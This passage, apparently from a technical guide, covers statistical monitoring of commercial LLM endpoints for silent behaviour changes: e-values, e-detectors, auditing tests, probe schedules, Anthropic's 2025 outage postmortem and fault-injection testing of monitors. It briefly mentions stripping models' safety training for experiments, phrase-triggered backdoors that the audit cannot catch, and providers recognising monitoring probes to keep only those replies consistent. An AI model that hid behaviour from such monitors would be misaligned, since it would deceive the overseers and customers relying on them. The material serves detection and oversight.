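Many drift tests produce p-values, which can't simply be multiplied and compared with a limit. The obvious conversion, 1/p, fails because its expected value is infinite when nothing has changed. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe a family of conversions that work, κp^(κ−1) for any κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2 this becomes

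e = 1/(2√p).

On an unchanged endpoint p is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1.

| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.000625 | 20 |

If two successive checks on independent data each give a p-value of 0.01, the e-values multiply to 5 × 5 = 25, which passes the limit of 20. A p-value of 0.05 has to occur four times in a row to pass it, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces the product.

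Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence. A morning with 24 refusals has a p-value of about 0.001, which converts to an e-value of about 16, while the bet designed for exactly that change gives 152. Another valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.01 into 9, where the first conversion gives 5, but it gives zero when p = 1. After one such check, the gambler would have no money left for any later bet.

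### Long quiet periods and restarts

The expected value of the product stays at 1 on an unchanged endpoint, but the product usually shrinks. Rare runs in which it grows very large by chance keep the average at 1. With e = 1/(2√p), the logarithm of the product falls by 0.19 per check on average, so a typical product shrinks by about 18% per check.

After 100 quiet checks, the product is typically around 0.000000004. If the endpoint then changes and every check gives p = 0.01, the product needs about 14 checks to reach 20, compared with two for a new product. After 1,000 quiet checks, it needs about 122. GLIDE warns of a similar delay in its own monitor, which averages over the entire history, and recommends averaging over only recent batches if the operator wants to detect recent drift.

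Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet at every check. Their e-detector adds up the results of all the bets started so far. If eₜ is the e-value from check t, the total follows a simple rule:

Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

The gambler adds one unit before each check, so the total can't fall far below the value of a fresh bet. With p = 0.01 at every check, the total rises from zero to 5, 30, 155, 780, 3,905 and 19,530 over six checks.

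An e-detector also gives a different guarantee. It controls the average run length, which is the expected number of checks before a false alarm, instead of the probability of ever raising one. After t checks the gambler has put in t units, and if the endpoint hasn't changed, the expected total is at most t. If the gambler decides along the way when to stop, the expected total is still at most the expected number of checks. So if the alarm requires a total of 1/α, the expected number of checks before a false alarm is at least 1/α.

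A limit of 20 therefore means different things in the two procedures. For a single product, it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. For an e-detector, it guarantees an average run length of only 20 checks, less than a day of hourly checks. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms with hourly checks, the limit has to be 8,760.

Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise that keeps the 5% guarantee. Each new bet starts with less than one unit, and the starting amounts add up to at most 1. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the three procedures when every check after the change gives p = 0.01. The middle column uses starting amounts of 1/(t(t + 1)), which add up to 1.

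| Quiet checks before the change | Single product, limit 20 | Shrinking new bets, limit 20 | E-detector, limit 8,760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 checks | 3 checks | 6 checks |
| 100 | about 14 | at most 8 | at most 6 |
| 1,000 | about 122 | at most 11 | at most 6 |

A single product suits an audit with a definite start, such as comparing a model before and after a planned update, but an endpoint monitor that may run for months before anything happens needs to restart the product.

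An alternative e-detector uses Mₜ = eₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1), which is the multiplicative form of CUSUM. With the same limit, it never raises an alarm earlier than the sum does, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator can't use past data to work out a smaller limit for the CUSUM version.

Their method does not require a model of how readings are distributed. In one example, they monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each basketball game, assuming only that it never exceeds 80 points. They looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to above +1. With a limit of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. This is only one series, and fans already knew about the change, but probe scores also have a fixed range and no obvious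 distribution.

### An audit that tolerates harmless change

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to language models. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their test sends each new prompt to a baseline model and to the current model, and a scorer gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches how the two models' scores differ, then bets on the next batch. If the two scores are b and b′, each prompt multiplies the money by

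(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε).

The network's outputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the test cannot lose all its money on a single prompt. If the two models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same expected value, so the bet is fair. The test raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

The tolerance ε is the largest change the operator accepts as harmless. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that difference is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money from a tolerated change.

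#### Toxicity without a tolerance

The first experiments set ε to zero. The team removed the safety training from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe replies, and saved ten versions of each model along the way. They used the Perspective API to score the models' replies to a public set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

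With up to 2,000 prompts per test and 48 repetitions, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions further from the original took fewer prompts to detect, often only a few hundred.

For the null test, the team compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The team also compared each of the ten fine-tuned Llama versions with itself 24 times. Nine produced no false alarms, and one produced two (8%).

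The team then compared their test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They reran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts on all the data collected so far, up to 160 times per run.

| Unchanged model | False alarms, betting test | False alarms, repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
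| Mistral 7B | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Richter and colleagues conclude that repetition inflated the standard test's error rate for two of the three models. With four false alarms against one, though, the difference could easily be chance. The standard test also raised false alarms in far fewer runs than the 40% or so that the calculation at the start of this section gives for 160 checks of growing data. This is probably because both samples were responses to the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than those of independent samples. The argument for the betting test therefore depends more on the mathematics than on this experiment.

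#### Tests with a tolerance

In the next experiment, a hypothetical outside auditor checks whether training on unrelated tasks has made Llama 3 8B more toxic. The team fine-tuned five versions, each on a different group of tasks, such as mathematics or translation. The strictest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance they measured after changing only the original model's sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's distance from the original.

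One version, fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator who guessed an update's risk from its subject would probably have overlooked this one.

For another version, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two tolerance values where the false alarm rate should have been at most 5%. The paper gives the chance of this as 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms, and the probability of three or more is about 12%. Bad luck is therefore a plausible explanation, as is an inaccurate tolerance. The team had to estimate the distances with a neural network, and for two versions of Llama the estimates kept rising as they added training data. If an estimate is too low, a change that the operator meant to accept can trigger an alarm.

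The translation experiment simulates a developer who accepts any change no larger than the effect of a better prompt. The quality measure is BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Llama 3 8B, 0.168 | Llama 3 70B, 0.079 |
| Baseline with example translations in the prompt | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Replacement | Aya 23 8B, 0.297 | Aya 23 35B, 0.123 |
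| Tolerance ε | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | detected in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts | not detected in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

The larger replacement improved on its baseline by over half, but the better prompt had achieved almost the same improvement, so the change passed the test. A tolerance based on one model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

The test sends every prompt to both models, but the old one may no longer be available to an endpoint customer. The customer could store the baseline model's replies to several thousand prompts in advance and use each once. Richter and colleagues caution that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers. It tolerated random errors in the scorer better. When the team added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but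 eventually reached the same detection rates.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues run Stability Monitor on commercial endpoints to detect any change in the served model. In each round, the system sends 800 requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts, and asks for only a few tokens in reply. Another model converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The 800 embeddings form the endpoint's fingerprint.

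To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

2 × (average distance between a baseline reply and a new reply) − (average distance between two baseline replies) − (average distance between two new replies).

The method sums the results across all prompts and obtains a p-value from a permutation test, as Model Equality Testing does. It then uses e-value methods to combine the p-values obtained since the last baseline, and reports a change when the combined evidence passes a threshold.

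Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves. They let it collect a few hourly fingerprints, made one change, and counted the fingerprints until the alarm.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantisation | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
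| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change caused exactly one alarm. The temperature result shows what accumulation can add. With the conversion e = 1/(2√p) and a threshold of 20, the product would pass the threshold after 18 checks if the p-values were typically about 0.18. An ordinary test would not treat any of these p-values as a sign of change, and a persistence rule that counts p-values below 5% would rarely respond. This calculation is only an illustration, because the paper gives neither its conversion nor its threshold.

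There is less evidence from commercial endpoints. Parasail confirmed a hardware switch, which supports one of the alarms. In November 2025, the monitor reported a change at almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi-K2 endpoint and none at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have kept changing something, or its replies may always have varied from hour to hour. In the second case, the assumption of "no change" is false at every check, and accumulating evidence against it will keep producing alarms. A tolerance like the one in Richter's test could allow for such variation, but Stability Monitor doesn't have one.

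### Two conditions for the guarantee

Multiplying e-values is safe only if each one has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier ones were. Vovk and Wang call such e-values sequential, and independent e-values always qualify. Stability Monitor, however, compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline. If that baseline contains unusual replies, later p-values will tend to be low even if the endpoint hasn't changed.

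In a simple model, each fingerprint is a single number with normal noise, and the baseline is as noisy as every later reading. With e = 1/(2√p), the product then tends to grow whenever the baseline is more than 1.41 standard deviations from the true average. This happens for 16% of baselines, all of which eventually lead to a false alarm, although the method was supposed to limit the chance of one to 5%. The 16% figure would be different for a distance that combines many prompts, but the p-values would still depend on one another.

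Vovk and Wang show that averaging e-values, instead of multiplying them, is valid however they depend on each other. But two e-values of 5 then combine to 5 instead of 25, and the 5% limit applies only to one planned check, not to all checks together. A larger baseline is more practical. If it contains ten times as many replies as each later round, the share of baselines that make a false alarm certain falls from 16% to about 1% in the simple model. The operator can also divide the stored replies into batches and use each one for a single comparison. The pharmacy chain's 2,800 baseline replies would then last 14 mornings.

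Leshin and colleagues don't discuss this dependence or report a false-alarm rate. No extra alarms occurred in their controlled tests or on Moonshot's endpoint, which suggests that false alarms are not very frequent, but the controlled tests were short. A false alarm from an unlucky baseline would probably look much like the slow detection of the temperature change, because both can build up from many slightly low p-values.

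The second condition is that a p-value must not be zero, because 1/(2√p) is then infinite and triggers an alarm regardless of earlier evidence. Leshin and colleagues compute the p-value as the fraction of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one, which is zero if none do. With B random shuffles, an unchanged endpoint produces a zero with probability of about 1/(B + 1). An hourly monitor with 1,000 shuffles would therefore raise about nine false alarms a year from zeros alone.

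The standard correction counts the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large)/(B + 1).

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001 and the largest e-value is 15.8, so a single check can't reach a limit of 20, which would take at least 1,599 shuffles. The paper does not give the number of shuffles or explain how the monitor treats p-values of zero, so the four immediate detections may have come from very small p-values or zeros.

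## Probe interval, cost and detection delay

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor took 18 rounds to flag a small change in temperature. That is 18 hours with hourly rounds and 18 days with daily ones. A shorter probe interval reduces the delay, but the operator must then pay for more requests or send fewer in each round.

### The parts of the delay

A change can be detected only after the next round of probes has run and the replies have been scored. If that round misses the change, detection takes further rounds.

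Suppose the monitor judges each round separately, starts one every Δ hours and detects the change in any given round with probability β. The change is equally likely to come at any moment between two rounds, so the average wait for the next one is Δ/2. On average it takes 1/β rounds to detect the change. The first of these is already in the wait, and each of the other 1/β − 1 adds Δ hours. If scoring takes s hours, the expected delay is

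Δ/2 + Δ(1/β − 1) + s.

With rounds every six hours and immediate scoring, the average detection delay is 3 + 4 = 7.0 hours for β = 0.6 and 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 hours for β = 0.95. The difference is larger in the slowest cases. To be 95% sure of detecting the change, the test with β = 0.6 needs four rounds, which can take up to 24 hours, while the test with β = 0.95 needs one round, which takes at most six hours.

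Slow confirmation of alarms can make a shorter probe interval less useful. If a pharmacist confirms the pharmacy chain's alarms once a day, the average delay at β = 0.6 rises from 7 hours to 19. Halving the probe interval from six hours to three would then save only 3.5 of those 19 hours.

The formula also assumes that each round has an independent chance of detecting the change. A power of 60% could instead mean that the probes always detect 60% of changes and never detect the rest. More frequent rounds would then find the detectable changes sooner, but finding the rest would require different prompts.

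### Frequent rounds or large rounds

An operator who can afford twice as many probes a day can either halve the interval or double the size of each round. Let b be the power of a round at its present size and B the power of a round twice as large. Halving the interval gives an expected delay of (Δ/2)(1/b − 1/2), and doubling the round gives Δ(1/B − 1/2). Halving is therefore faster when

1/b < 2/B − 1/2.

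B cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at least 1.5, and halving the interval always gives faster detection if b is above two thirds. At lower power, the answer depends on how much power the larger round would add. For example, if doubling the round size raises the power from 30% to 70%, it reduces the delay more than halving the interval does.

This comparison leaves out false alarms. More frequent checks need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, and that lowers the power of each round. The next table accounts for this. It assumes that the monitor sends 1,600 probes a day, the normal pass rate is 90%, and the operator accepts one false alarm a year. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and the baseline is known exactly, and it excludes scoring time.

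| Interval | Probes per round | Threshold, in standard errors | Delay for a 6-point fall | Delay for a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,600 | 2.8 | 12 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 hours | 800 | 3.0 | 6 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 hours | 400 | 3.2 | 4.6 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 hours | 200 | 3.4 | 9 hours | 5 days |
| 1 hour | 67 | 3.7 | 49 hours | 20 days |

Six-hour rounds are best for the larger fall and daily rounds for the smaller one. Hourly rounds do badly on both because the monitor tests each small round separately and then discards the result. The 3-point fall shifts an hourly reading by only 0.8 standard errors, so a reading crosses the threshold of 3.7 standard errors about once in 500 rounds.

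A CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive rounds, avoids most of this waste. Suppose the operator designs one for the 3-point fall and sets it to give one false alarm a year. With hourly rounds, it detects the 3-point fall after about 20 hours on average and the 6-point fall after about 7. Daily rounds are still faster for the 3-point fall, because all 1,600 probes go out at once after the change, while the hourly schedule takes most of a day to send as many. The hourly CUSUM is faster for severe changes. It would detect a 20-point fall in less than two hours, compared with an average of 12 hours for daily rounds.

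### Faults that end before the next round

If a fault lasts L hours and L is shorter than the probe interval Δ, the probability that a round falls within the fault is L/Δ. A daily round has a 3/24, or 1/8, chance of falling within a three-hour fault. If the round has a power of 60%, the overall chance of detection is 7.5%. A daily round would have had a two-in-three chance of falling within Grok's July 2025 fault, which was live for 16 hours.

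Combining rounds does not help if only one round falls within the fault. To detect a three-hour fault with 95% probability when each round has 60% power, the monitor needs four rounds during the fault, or one every 45 minutes.

Short faults can also recur. If a server fault occurs every afternoon from two to five, a monitor that runs at six every morning will never detect it. A monitor that runs at a random time each day has a 1/8 chance of sampling the fault each day and a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. Choosing one random time within each calendar day raises the average wait for the next round only from 12 hours to 14. The baseline should follow the same random schedule, since readings may vary with the hour.

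Random timing may also make probes harder for a provider to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues consider the possibility that a provider identifies monitoring queries and keeps only its replies to them consistent. They argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

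Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time and affected only some requests. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Models | Start | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | from 4 September | some short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs |
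| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | the software sometimes dropped the most probable token |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

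Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users described. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude can recover from an isolated mistake and still complete the task, and admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred.

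The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. A monitor that always ran at a quiet hour might therefore never have triggered the bug.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters because a test on a separate server cannot detect when the live service sends requests to the wrong machines.

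Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code in spring 2026. Reasoning effort was lower for 34 days, a bug affected idle sessions for 15 days, and a harmful line was in the system prompt for four days. Each fault affected a different part of the traffic, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. A daily monitor would have run at least three or four times during each fault, so the probe interval was not the main obstacle to detection.

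The harmful prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set. If this means 3 percentage points, an ordinary comparison of two rounds near a 90% pass rate would need about 1,600 probes in each round to detect the drop reliably. Detecting the idle-session bug required testing in the right software as well as after the right idle time, because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions.

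### When only some requests are affected

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from the average pass rate. If it affects a share f of requests and changes their pass rate by δ, the overall pass rate changes by only fδ. The number of probes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so detecting this fault takes 1/f² times as many probes as detecting one that changes the pass rate of every request by δ. When f is 16%, that is about 39 times as many.

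Some faults leave a sign that a working model would practically never produce, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer about ibuprofen. The monitor then needs only one affected reply. Among n independent probes, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 16%, this reaches 95% with 18 probes. The table compares the two approaches for a hypothetical fault that lowers the pass rate from 90% to 70% on the requests it affects. The third column gives the number of probes needed per round for an 80% chance of detection when the monitor compares two rounds at a 5% false-alarm rate.

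| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Probes to detect the fall | Probes to see a sign at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 36 | 1 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 1,380 | 18 |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 550,000 | 373 |

The last column assumes that every affected reply contains the sign. In Anthropic's case, the stray characters appeared only occasionally, and the company has not published how often. If one affected reply in ten contained them, 186 probes would be needed instead of 18. Longer replies give the characters more chances to appear, so a probe that asks for a single token is poorly suited to finding them.

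The 16% figure comes from the routing error, which made the affected replies worse but gave no comparable sign. In the weeks when it affected 0.8% of requests, almost no customer could have detected it from an average score. Even on 31 August, a customer would have had to run a large round of probes near the worst hour to detect it.

If there is a sign, the operator can also look for it in live traffic. The pharmacy chain could scan every reply to an English question for Thai or Chinese characters without sending extra requests. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident.

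### Accounts, platforms and regions

The calculation for 18 probes assumes that each one has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to receive the follow-up requests too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message, and some were affected much more than others.

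Anthropic does not explain what tied a follow-up request to its server. If it was the conversation, each probe in a new conversation would have had a new chance of reaching a faulty server. But a provider could also assign servers by account or network connection. A monitor with one account might then stay on working servers for weeks while other customers got bad replies. If 16% of accounts were on faulty servers, a single-account monitor would have an 84% chance of missing the fault, however many probes it sent. The chance that at least one account is affected rises to 58% with five accounts and 96% with 18.

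Sticky routing makes a fault easier to detect if the operator keeps a separate reading for each account. An affected account shows the fault at full strength, so about 36 probes can reveal a fall that would take 1,380 probes to detect in the pooled average. The threshold must be somewhat stricter because the monitor tests several accounts.

The platform the probes are sent through matters even more. The routing error reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but on Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. The output corruption affected neither Bedrock nor Vertex AI. Probes sent through Vertex AI would therefore have given a customer of Anthropic's own API almost no warning.

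These cases suggest some rules for a monitor:

- Send probes through the same platform, region and software version that customers use. Anthropic reports no differences between regions, but a provider may use different chips in different places.
- Start most probes in a new conversation and over a new connection. If the product has long sessions, include some follow-up questions and some sessions that resume after a pause.
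- Spread the probes over several accounts where the provider's terms allow it, and compare the accounts with one another as well as with the baseline.
- Choose a random time within each interval, and record the time, account and platform with every reply.

Splitting the probes across accounts and regions leaves fewer for each combination. An operator with 200 probes a day can't test ten accounts in five regions with useful precision, and would do better to cover the few routes that carry most customer requests.

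### What regular benchmark schedules have cost and found

DailyBench was an early attempt to run a benchmark continuously. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a broad set of language-model tests, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At that rate, each run of one model cost 25 cents, and a full year of testing all five models would have cost $1,825. Logprob tracking with one reply an hour costs $0.14 a year per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues do not report what DailyBench found.

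The more recent *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on everyday tasks, such as identifying birds, reading transit maps and solving ciphers. It has just over 100 tests in 11 groups, gives each model one attempt at each test, and runs at 2 a.m. Eastern time. A complete run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour, so running every model daily would cost roughly $18,000 a year. To save money, the team ran five of the more expensive models less often. If a model is tested once a week, the next round comes an average of 3.5 days after a change in its behaviour, and detection may take longer.

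From 17 to 31 August 2026, scores fluctuated from day to day, but no model showed a consistent trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 changed places more than once. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take the fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and get worse after release.

Chance could explain much of this. The two models averaged 73% and 72%. With about 105 independent tests and one attempt at each, a single score near 73% has a standard error of up to 4.3 points, so models one point apart should often swap ranks. The true noise is probably smaller because the same questions return every day. Repeated runs on the same day would have shown how much smaller, but the paper reports none.

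The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, which may also be due to the test. They can't process images, so they took only the 35 tests in the four text-based groups. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error for 35 tests can be as high as 6 percentage points.

In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, and its score fell slightly the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the drop and the alteration are connected, but chance alone usually produces a fall after a record score, and they don't give the date of the alteration.

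GardenBench also marks correct answers wrong if they include extra text, and the Anthropic models often added their reasoning. The score could therefore fall because of formatting alone, as in the 2023 code test of GPT-4.

Another regular test, *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025), is smaller. It recommends replaying a set of 52 questions hourly or daily, and gives the example of a Turkish version whose accuracy falls by 18 points after a tokeniser update. At a normal accuracy of 90%, 52 independent questions can detect a fall of about 17 points 80% of the time, but only with a 5% false-alarm rate per check. If an hourly monitor may raise only one false alarm a year, the fall must be about 27 points to be detected as often, so a single round would usually miss the Turkish fall.

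*Did They Nerf Claude?* is a public tracker that asks Claude models 50 difficult science questions twice a day through an ordinary subscription. This avoids API charges, but the site has removed 21 rows of results because the subscription reached its weekly limit or part of the service failed. A monitor should record such gaps separately, as with unanswered probes.

Small daily tests can still find small changes if the operator combines many days. Hacker News user qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that MarginLab's daily tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% in Claude Code's accuracy on programming tasks over a month. The post is only a brief summary. If accuracy was near 50% and the fall was 4 points, detecting it reliably would take about 2,450 independent tasks on each side of the comparison. Few operators could run that many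 programming tasks every day, so a tracker like this has to pool results over weeks.

### Two-stage schedules

A monitor can run different probes at different intervals. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public tracker that runs small probes every hour to catch sharp drops and a coding test every four hours. The tracker runs a separate Page–Hinkley detector on each of its three groups of tests.

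A two-stage schedule uses cheap probes to decide when to run expensive ones. For example, an operator might run logprob tracking every hour, with ten single-token replies per check and a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. Each alarm would trigger a round of 1,600 behavioural probes. The operator would also run this round once a week, in case the cheap probes miss something.

On an unchanged endpoint, the hourly checks trigger about nine large rounds a year. Because there are so few, the triggered rounds can use a 5% threshold and still raise only 0.4 false alarms a year. The weekly rounds can use a 1% threshold, which adds 0.5. The total is about one false alarm a year, as in the earlier table, but a triggered round has a 99% chance of detecting a 3-point fall, compared with 89% for the daily round.

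| Schedule | Behavioural probes per year | Average delay for a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Large round every hour | 14 million | 1 hour |
| Large round every day | 584,000 | 15 hours |
| Two stages | about 97,000, plus 87,600 single-token replies | under 1 hour if the cheap probes react, 3.8 days if they do not |

The two-stage figure assumes that the hourly check detects 90% of the changes that affect its results, and it leaves out the time the large round takes. The hourly check misses changes that don't affect its results, such as a filter that applies only to questions about medicines. If more than about one in six harmful changes is of this kind, the two-stage schedule detects harmful changes more slowly on average than daily large rounds, although it uses only a sixth as many behavioural probes. An operator who worries about such changes can run the scheduled large round more often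 than weekly.

The large second-stage round should start at once, because a short fault may be over within hours. The operator should repeat it a few hours later before treating the change as lasting. If the first large round fails and the repeat passes, the fault may have been real but brief.

The triggered round should also run on the account and platform where the alarm occurred, and on some others. If only the original account gets worse replies, the operator may have found a partial fault, which a round sent only through new accounts could have missed.

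## Testing a monitor and knowing what it misses

An operator should also test the finished monitor, because power calculations don't reveal coding errors like the one that silenced ADWIN in Şenol's study. Past incidents are a poor test because, as Gaikwad points out, a real incident has no independently known start time, so the operator can only guess the detection delay. Faults that the monitor missed also leave no trace, so nobody can work out what share it caught.

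### Fault injection

In fault injection, a tester changes the behaviour of a test endpoint at a recorded time and checks whether and when the monitor raises an alarm. The pharmacy chain could build such an endpoint by placing a small relay program between its monitor and the hosted model. Normally the relay passes every message on unaltered. At a random time it starts to do one of the following:

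- add a line to the system prompt that asks for more caution about children
- raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0
- send the requests to an older or smaller model
- replace a fixed share of the answers with refusals.

Replacing answers with refusals gives the tester exact control over the size of the fault. If the model normally refuses 6% of the questions, replacing 6.4% of its answers raises the refusal rate to 12%. However, this method spreads the extra refusals evenly over the probes, whereas a real edit may make the model refuse a few questions every time. The tester should therefore also run the chain with altered prompts.

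Whether a monitor detects a fault also depends on how the fault develops over time. Gaikwad distinguishes step faults, which start at full strength, from ramps, which grow steadily, and intermittent faults, which come and go. A monitor that compares adjacent windows might detect every step but miss every ramp. It may also detect a rise in refusals quickly but never detect that the model has begun to make unsupported claims, so the tester should report results for each kind of fault separately.

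### A draft test procedure

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, sets out a procedure for such tests. It is an Internet-Draft from August 2026 by an independent author. Drafts of this kind are work in progress, not standards, and this one expires in February 2027. It sets no pass mark and contains no test results. Gaikwad wrote it for systems that monitor live traffic, but most of it also suits probe monitors:

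1. Freeze the monitor's settings, including its thresholds, window and scorer version, and declare what will count as an alarm. Any later change starts a new series of tests.
2. Record a baseline that is at least ten times as long as the window.
3. Apply one fault and wait for the alarm. If none has come after at least 20 windows, record the fault as missed.
4. Remove the fault and wait until the readings are back within one standard deviation of their normal average and no alarm is active. Without this quiet period, the monitor's memory of one trial could affect the next.
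5. Repeat this at least 20 times for every combination of fault type, size and timing.
6. Run the monitor without faults for at least as long as the faults lasted in total, and count the false alarms.

The tester reports the median and 95th-percentile detection delays and the number of missed faults. Missed faults have no delay, so they are left out of the median, and a monitor that catches one fault in ten can still have a short median delay. The draft also requires any published delay to include the false-alarm count for the same settings.

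The tester runs a binary search to find the smallest detectable fault. Suppose the chain wants its monitor to detect at least 16 of 20 faults. The monitor misses this target when refusals rise by 4 points and meets it when they rise by 12. The chain tries the midpoint, 8 points, and the monitor meets the target. It meets the target again at 6 points but misses it at 5. The chain reports 6 points as the smallest detectable fault, along with the 1-point gap between the last success and the last failure.

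With 20 trials, the search can easily go wrong by chance. A monitor that truly detects 80% of faults of a given size has only a 63% chance of catching at least 16 of 20. If it catches fewer, the search moves on to larger faults and never returns to smaller ones. Running more trials at the sizes near the final answer is safer.

Gaikwad also stops the search at twice the standard deviation of the baseline readings, arguing that smaller faults look the same as normal variation. That limit is too strict for a monitor that combines several rounds. A CUSUM with the usual settings (k = 0.5, h = 5) detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten readings on average.

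A daily monitor makes the full procedure very slow. If the chain's monitor takes two days to detect a fault and three more to clear its window, 20 trials of just one type and size of fault take 100 days. On a test endpoint, the chain can run the rounds back to back. At ten minutes a round, the same 100 rounds take about 17 hours, and it can convert the detection delay from rounds to days afterwards. It still has to count false alarms on the real schedule, because a 17-hour test is too short to cover a weekly cycle.

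### What the counts can show

Catching all 20 faults in 20 trials still leaves considerable doubt about a monitor's detection rate. A monitor with a true rate of 86% would catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so the result only supports a rate above about 86% (with 95% confidence).

| Faults detected in 20 trials | Detection rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 86% |
| 18 | above 72% |
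| 16 | above 60% |

It takes 59 detections in 59 trials to show, with 95% confidence, that a monitor's detection rate is above 95%. One detection in one trial shows only that the rate is above 5%. This is a reason for caution about Leshin and colleagues' validation of Stability Monitor, which reports one result for each kind of change.

The false alarm rate takes even longer to measure. A monitor that raises one false alarm every ten days on average has a 5% chance of raising none in 30 days, so a month without one doesn't rule out that rate. To support a claim of at most one a year, the operator needs three years without a false alarm, or 30 days without one on each of 37 unchanged endpoints.

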